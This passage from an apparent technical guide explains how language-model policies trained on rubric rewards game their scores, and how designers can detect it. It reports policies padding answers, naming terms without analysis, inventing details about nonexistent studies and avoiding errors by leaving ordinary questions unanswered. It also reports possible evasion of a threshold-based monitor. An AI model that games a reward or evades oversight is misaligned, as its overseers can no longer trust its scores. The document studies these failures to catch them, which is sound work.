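| Hard gates on GEAR's links | A small judge, across many links | The benchmarks' rubrics, a different judge | 2.4 points below the plain sum |

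Judging errors are the most likely reason. Suppose the judge's score for the main result in the example rises from 0.45 to 0.55. With hard gates at 0.5, the total rises from 0.23 to 0.73, while GEAR's total rises only from 0.52 to 0.60. A small error near the threshold can change which response training favors. A program that checks maths answers seldom makes such errors.

HealthBench rubrics have about 11 links each, which makes this worse because wrong rejections add up across prerequisites, as they do within a conjunctive group. Human annotators also found that about 8% of a sample of 180 links were invalid, and a hard gate on an invalid link removes credit for no reason.

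Another experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests that strictness alone isn't the problem. They raised all the retention factors to the fourth power, so that a weak prerequisite retained 13% of the dependent score and a strong one 0.16%. This is almost as strict as a hard gate, yet Qwen's average was 68.0, above the plain sum. The strict version still used the judge's probabilities, whereas the hard gates on HealthBench used its yes-or-no decisions. Strict rules may therefore work better with the judge's probabilities than with a yes-or-no threshold.

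Hard gates also withheld a lot of credit that responses deserved. In 300 cases labelled by people, the gates kept only 23% of the credit for criteria whose prerequisites were met, while GEAR kept 65%. However, GEAR let a little unearned credit through. When hard gates remove most of a rubric's points, more responses in a group get similar totals and the judge's noise has more influence on the advantages.

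The type of test may also explain some of the difference. Conjunctive groups outperformed the sum on physicians' criteria that were not used in training. Lv and colleagues tested on new prompts but with the same kind of rubric as in training, which gives partial credit that hard gates discard. The type of test can't explain all of the difference, because conjunctive groups also raised coverage, the score on case-specific criteria like those used in training.

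It also limits what GEAR's results show. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, policies improved on case-specific criteria while their appropriateness fell by half, and a test like Lv and colleagues' would have missed this. Better judges don't remove the concern. With GPT-4.1 grading HealthBench, GEAR still scored 6.3 points higher than the plain sum, but again on the benchmark's rubrics. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of responses, people preferred GEAR's in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties. But their choices reflect how well the responses seemed to fit the rubric, not an expert's view of whether they were correct.

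## How can designers detect what the total score hides?

Hard gates did better than the plain sum in some experiments and worse in others, so a designer can't tell from the formula alone whether a reward will be gamed. The designer has to test the reward on the task, and can start before training.

### Editing answers before training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a test on the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The researchers changed each answer in one specific way, rescored it, and recorded how much the reward moved on a 100-point scale.

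| Edit | Weighted sum | Conjunctive groups | ProRubric | Holistic rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase is the control because it keeps the meaning, so a change of about one point is weak evidence that the content changed. Under the weighted sum, deleting the key advice lowered the total by no more than that, while naming an item raised it by about seven points. An answer that drops the advice and adds a medical term would score about six points higher.

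None of the four rewards dropped much after the deletion, possibly because the untrained model's answers already missed most of the criteria and had little credit left to lose.

The test partly predicted the results of training. Of the seven medical rewards tested, the plain sum added the most points for naming an item, and the policy trained on it ended with the lowest appropriateness. ProRubric with an added criterion about staying in scope deducted 3.9 points for the same edit, and its policy ended with the highest appropriateness. Among the other five, the score change did not closely track the policy's final appropriateness. The researchers also chose edits that mirror what trained policies do, which a designer with a new reward won't know in advance.

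Rewarding unrequested content doesn't always predict harm, either. The summed reward gave almost as many points for such content in writing (18.9), where training helped, as in medicine (22.7).

### A test for the research summary

For the research-summary reward, a designer could take the untrained policy's summaries of 100 papers and make the same five edits to each. The table shows invented average changes, with totals calculated from the usual weights.

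| Edit | Accuracy (0.4) | Coverage (0.3) | Clarity (0.2) | Format (0.1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0 | 0 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.010 |
| Reverse the main result | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.080 |
| Delete the main limitation | 0 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.005 |
| Add four headings | 0 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.40 | +0.060 |
| Name three more results without explaining them | 0 | +0.20 | −0.05 | 0 | +0.050 |

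If the effects are additive, a summary that reverses the main result can still gain 0.03 overall by adding headings and naming three more results. The component columns help locate the fault. Reversing the result lowers the accuracy score by only 0.20, so the accuracy judge needs checking before the weights do. Deleting the limitation barely changes the coverage score, probably because the coverage criteria don't mention it.

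The designer should also compare these changes with the usual spread of totals in a GRPO group, which was about 0.079 for the earlier four summaries. Adding headings would therefore raise a summary's advantage by roughly three-quarters of a point, a strong incentive for such an easy change.

### Finding tricks nobody thought of

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, used patterns in their data to choose which edits to try. They trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters against learned reward models that output a single score, and used two larger reward models to estimate true quality. They looked for pairs of responses that the larger models scored almost equally but the training reward model scored very differently. A judge described how the responses in 228 such pairs differed. Five features appeared mainly in the responses that the training reward model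 scored higher: structured formatting, bulleted key points, concluding summaries, lists of resources and disclaimers.

The researchers also wrote programs that removed one behaviour at a time from the trained policies' responses. For one policy, formatting accounted for 35% of the unearned gain in reward at step 600 but none at step 100. Testing only early responses would have missed this, so it's worth repeating the test on later checkpoints. All eight removals together explained only 6% to 30% of the unearned gain, so testing for known tricks leaves most of it unexplained.

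Designers can also write bad answers on purpose and check how the reward scores them. The instructions in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* call for some responses that discuss the method but never give the requested answer, and others that are fluent and authoritative but off topic. If either kind scores well, the reward has a fault.

### Watching components during training

The total score rises whether a policy is improving or gaming the reward, so designers should plot every component alongside the total. In Yuan and colleagues' maths experiment, such a plot showed accuracy falling while the total rose.

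Average scores still don't show which scores occur together in the same response. If half the responses are accurate and half are well formatted, the share that is well formatted but wrong could be anything from zero to a half. Yuan and colleagues therefore also tracked how many responses had the shortcut profile: a wrong answer but full marks for format and length. This profile quickly became the most common. Their averages at step 40 imply that at least 79% of responses were wrong but had the right format and earned at least some credit for length.

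With graded scores, the designer has to define what counts as a shortcut. For the research summary, it could be an accuracy below 0.5 with at least 0.9 on two other components, as in summary B. The count is most useful among the highest-scoring responses, because training reinforces those responses. Wang, Hao and colleagues looked for their planted biases in the same group.

These counts require detailed records. *What Broke & Why* recommends saving every response with its component scores and flags for particular behaviours, so that a designer can investigate new questions about an old run without repeating it.

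A model can also search the records for tricks that nobody has defined. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but isn't told which bias was planted. It compares early responses with late ones, proposes a trick and narrows down when it began. In the six runs where the policy had exploited a bias, the agent's best version came within 16 steps of the reference starting point in five and was off by 82 steps in the sixth, where the trick spread slowly. Monitors that read each step in isolation missed the trick in three of the six. The comparison included only runs with gaming, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

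### The self-internalization gap

Measuring the exploitation rate takes verdicts from three frontier judges on every criterion. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write 10 responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate how likely the policy would have been to write the same responses without seeing the rubric:

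gap = average of (ℓ_without − ℓ_with)

Here ℓ_with is a response's average log-probability per token when the policy is given the prompt and the rubric, and ℓ_without is the same average when it is given only the prompt. The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. If ℓ_with is −0.6 and ℓ_without is −0.9, the gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it. If training raises the gap to −0.1, a typical token is about 90% as likely.

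This works only if the responses written with the rubric are good. In medicine, the panel of strong judges gave these responses 0.75 before training, and their scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83. The policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 when it wrote without seeing the rubric.

Within each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise for most of a run will correlate highly even if they are unrelated, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. A designer could use this by stopping training when the gap stops closing. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across three policy sizes, this would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best. Choosing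 the checkpoint with the highest training score would have given one 0.45% to 1.81% below the best, so stopping on time had a small benefit.

The gap measures how closely the policy follows its rubric, so it can't be used to detect a bad rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, although the same panel preferred the untrained model's responses when it judged without a rubric.

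### Criteria kept out of training

After training, the designer can score the policy on criteria that were not part of the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with physicians' consensus criteria and found that appropriateness had fallen. The same judge scored appropriateness and coverage, so the difference between the two came from what the criteria required.

Designers learn little from criteria kept out of training if those criteria resemble the ones in the reward, as HealthBench's case-specific criteria did. For the research summary, a requirement of a different kind, such as whether a reader can tell how certain the main result is, would therefore be a better check than a few more coverage criteria.

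Special prompts can expose faults that ordinary test questions rarely trigger. Wang, Du and colleagues asked their policies about roughly 300 nonexistent things, such as studies, laws and companies. Policies trained against one reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of cases. Those trained against another did so in only 17% and 30% of cases, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. A designer who ran only the first test would have picked a policy that avoids errors by not answering.

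### Comparing responses without the rubric

In a blind comparison, a judge sees the prompt and two unlabelled responses, one from before training and one from after, but no rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed judges each pair in both orders and counted a win only if the verdict stayed the same. In medicine, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, the untrained model won 136 pairs and lost 71, and another 93 were undecided because of ties or inconsistent verdicts. It therefore won 66% of the decided pairs but 45% of all pairs.

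A judge's overall preference can also hide a weakness that a strength has made up for. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, unlike GPT-5.6-luna, mostly preferred the trained policy's answers in science. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro also checked whether the answers it had preferred avoided unhelpful material and repetition. Those from the trained policy passed at most 1% of the time, compared with 35% to 42% for those from the untrained model. Greater completeness had made up for the padding in the judge's overall preference, much as it would in a weighted sum. Designers therefore need separate ratings as well as an overall preference.

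The choice of judge matters too. Three judges scored the medical policies on the physicians' criteria.

| Judge | Untrained | Trained on the sum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | −28.1 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | −19.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | −8.2 |

All three showed a decline, but Doubao-lite, which comes from the same model family as the training judge, showed the smallest. A designer who checks a policy with a judge from the same family as the training judge may therefore underestimate the decline. Agreement between judges from different families is more reassuring, though they can still share a bias toward long or confident answers.

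Human readers could help settle such disagreements by comparing responses from before and after training, but neither Mahmoud and colleagues nor *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* included this comparison. Even 100 pairs, not counting ties, would give a rough answer, with a standard error of about five percentage points. For medical advice, the readers would have to be clinicians, because others may miss the errors.

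### Reading published scores

People outside a laboratory often see only the total. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* lists HealthBench's five categories as communication quality, instruction-following, accuracy, contextual understanding and completeness. In Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test, users have to switch on the breakdown by category. The public version's default judge is GPT-4o-mini, whereas OpenAI used GPT-4.1, so two published HealthBench scores may not be comparable.

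In Mahmoud and colleagues' results, the policy's total HealthBench score rose from 21.2% to 30.8%, which hid a decline on one type of criterion. The breakdown shows that responses met more of the criteria asking for facts (43.0%, up from 33.9%) but complied with fewer of those forbidding something (69.4%, down from 73.9%). The panel's rating of factual correctness also fell, from 4.78 to 4.36 out of 7.

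Some benchmarks now correct the total for length. *MDIA* (2026), a paper on a medical question-answering system, gives the rule for OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026. With scores from 0 to 1, it is

adjusted score = raw score − 0.0000294 × (characters beyond 2,000)

On a scale of 100, this deducts 2.94 points per 1,000 extra characters, so a response of 5,000 characters with a raw score of 70 gets 61.2. A reader who has both the raw and adjusted scores can calculate the average response length, as with NAVER's medical model.

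The length adjustment penalizes a necessary warning as much as padding, and its effect depends on where the penalty starts. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses the median length of ten models' responses instead of a fixed 2,000 characters. Longer responses lose points and shorter ones gain them, so a model's adjusted score depends partly on which other models are used to calculate the median. Any response with a safety-critical error stays at zero, however short it is.

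### When the check becomes a target

Developers are likely to optimise for any check they know about, as has already happened with the length adjustment. *MDIA* reports testing how scores varied with length, then instructing the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters. The average response shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which alone adds about 4.7 points to the adjusted score if the raw score stays the same. The instructions kept details that rubrics tend to reward, such as drug doses and warning signs, and cut introductions and transitions. Many readers would welcome these changes, so optimising for a check isn't always gaming.

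Adding a check to the reward can do harm. Policies that Wang, Du and colleagues trained without a length penalty beat their starting model in 66.6% of a judge's comparisons, but adding the penalty during training lowered the win rate to 60.4%.

The same researchers looked for signs that a policy learns to evade checks. During training, they checked some responses by replacing their rewards with the larger models' scores, minus a penalty for unearned reward. In one version, they checked a response whenever two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed amount. About 3.7% more responses than expected fell just below that threshold, compared with 0.1% when the checks were random, though the difference could be due to chance. The targeted checks still raised the win rate to 73.1%, so any evasion was limited. Random checks improved quality by about as much per check, and a policy can't avoid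 them by staying under a threshold.

A held-out criterion is under less optimization pressure because the policy never trains on it. It loses some of its independence if designers repeatedly use it to choose between rewards or checkpoints, and loses most of its independence if they add it to the reward. They then need a new criterion to test the result.
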